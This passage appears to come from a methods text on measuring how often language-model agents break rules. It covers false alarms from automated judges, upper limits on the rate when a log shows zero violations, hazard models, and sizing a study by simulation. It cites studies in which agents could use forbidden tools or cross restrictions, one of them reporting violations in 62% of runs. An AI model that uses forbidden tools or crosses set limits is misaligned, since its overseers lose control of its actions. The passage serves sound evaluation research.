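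The rarer the violations, the more accurate the judge has to be. If 1% of runs contain a violation and the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, about half of its flags are false. In *The Missing Boundary*, a blind judge agreed with the study's reference labels on all 250 runs of the high-risk condition, but only 95 of those runs were clean, so its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. Lee and colleagues ran their judge twice on 21 runs, and the two passes agreed on the violation path in all nine runs that had one. With only nine cases, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 28%, and both passes could make the same mistake.

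Showing with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of clean runs requires checking about 3,000 clean runs and finding no false alarms. Having a human check every flagged event is usually less work, because there are few flagged events when violations are rare. Removing the false alarms brings the number of violations needed back to 48, but it does not recover the violations the judge missed.

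### Logs with no violations

When a log has no violations, the Weibull likelihood has no peak. Any value of k fits almost perfectly if λ is large enough, so the log provides no information about the shape. It can only set an upper limit on the overall rate. If a share q of runs have a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)^n. The upper 95% limit is the q that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n.

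Of the studies of reasoning effort, Xu and Wu's *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) came closest to meeting Bouke's conditions, and it reports zero violations in 840 runs. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, did 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices and reviewing access rights, at the lowest and highest reasoning levels tested. In each task, the agent's goal was to complete every item in a queue, but the rules required it to set aside one item that a forbidden tool could have completed. A program checked the final state of each run and found no use of the tool.

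Zero in 840 limits the violation rate to 0.36% per run, but that figure depends on which runs one counts as evidence:

| Runs that count as independent evidence | Number | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, treated as interchangeable | 840 | 0.36% |
| One Terra group (one task version at one reasoning level) | 84 | 3.5% |
| One Sol group | 56 | 5.2% |
| Runs in which a message said the forbidden tool counted while the agent could still use it | 30 | 9.5% |
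| One per task, if all runs of a task always agree | 14 | 19% |

The first figure is a limit on the average over both models, both reasoning levels and all three task versions. In one version, the forbidden tool did not count toward the goal, so 280 of the 840 runs gave the agent little reason to use it. The fourth row is therefore the better limit for behaviour under temptation. The last row is the most pessimistic. The real degree of agreement between runs cannot be estimated from this log because every run had the same outcome.

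An upper limit on the violation rate at one run length is a weak basis for predicting the rate in longer runs. Xu and Wu capped runs at 20 tool steps, or 32 for the longest tasks. If the limit is 0.36% for 20 steps, then for 200 steps it is 3.5% with a flat hazard, 1.1% with k = 0.5 and 30% with k = 2. We can't determine which of these applies from clean 20-step runs, however many there are, although more of them would lower all three limits.

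Before calculating any limit, an evaluator should check that a violation was possible. Bouke cites Xu and Wu's study under a different title and attributes its zero count to software that blocks the forbidden tools, which would force that result whatever the agents tried. Xu and Wu describe a tool that would have completed the item, and they count a use whenever the environment accepted a call. By their description, the zero is informative, at least for the runs in which the item was still open. But their paper doesn't report how many calls were rejected, which would show whether any agent tried.

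*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. Because of a script error, two of its conditions ran only behind a gate that blocked forbidden requests, which forced the rate of completed crossings in those conditions to zero. The paper acknowledges this and uses the blocked attempts to measure what the agents did on their own. It found few attempts in 90 valid logs.

Zero violations can also be a real result that applies only to the scenarios tested. When *The Missing Boundary* restored the original restrictions in its high-risk condition, violations fell from 62% to none in 250 runs. The agents could still take the forbidden action, so the zero reflects their behaviour. If the runs were independent, the violation rate in those scenarios is at most 1.2%.

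### Checking the design by simulation

The formulas cover one complication at a time. Real studies have several, and simulation is the easiest way to combine them. *A sample size planning approach*, a paper on clinical trials, recommends it when the normal approximation is in doubt. The procedure there starts from Schoenfeld's formula and increases the sample until the simulated studies succeed often enough. For a log of first violations, the steps are:

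1. Choose the inputs: the number of tasks, the runs per task, the step limit, the share of runs with a violation, the value of k worth detecting, and the chance of finishing at each step. A pilot study or the published rates above can supply the violation share.
2. Draw a frailty Z for each task from a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance θ. Try several values of θ, since it is rarely known.
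3. Step through each run. At step t, a violation occurs with probability 1 − exp(−Z(t^k − (t − 1)^k)/λ^k). If there is none, the run finishes with the chosen probability. Adjust λ until the simulated share of violating runs matches the input.
4. Delete some violations and add false alarms at the rates expected from the judge.
5. Run the planned analysis on the simulated log, including its correction for clusters, and record whether it rejects a flat hazard.
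6. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The share of rejections is the power, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points near 80%.
7. Add tasks until the power is high enough.

If violations are rare and no run finishes early, simulating only the violations gives nearly the same answer much faster. The simulation places each violation at step τ × U^(1/k), where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

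The evaluator should then repeat the whole simulation with k = 1, which is a flat hazard. A sound analysis rejects a flat hazard in about 5% of these studies. In the agent from the discussion of frailty, 1% of runs have a hazard of 10% per step and the rest have none. This agent produces about 42 first violations in 4,800 runs of 20 steps, and the fitted k is about 0.65. The standard test then rejects a flat hazard in favor of a falling one in more than four of five simulated studies, although no run's hazard ever changes. Doubling the number of runs makes this error more likely. To avoid it, the evaluator has to change the design, either by running each task several times or by letting runs continue after a violation so that the positions of later violations can be compared.
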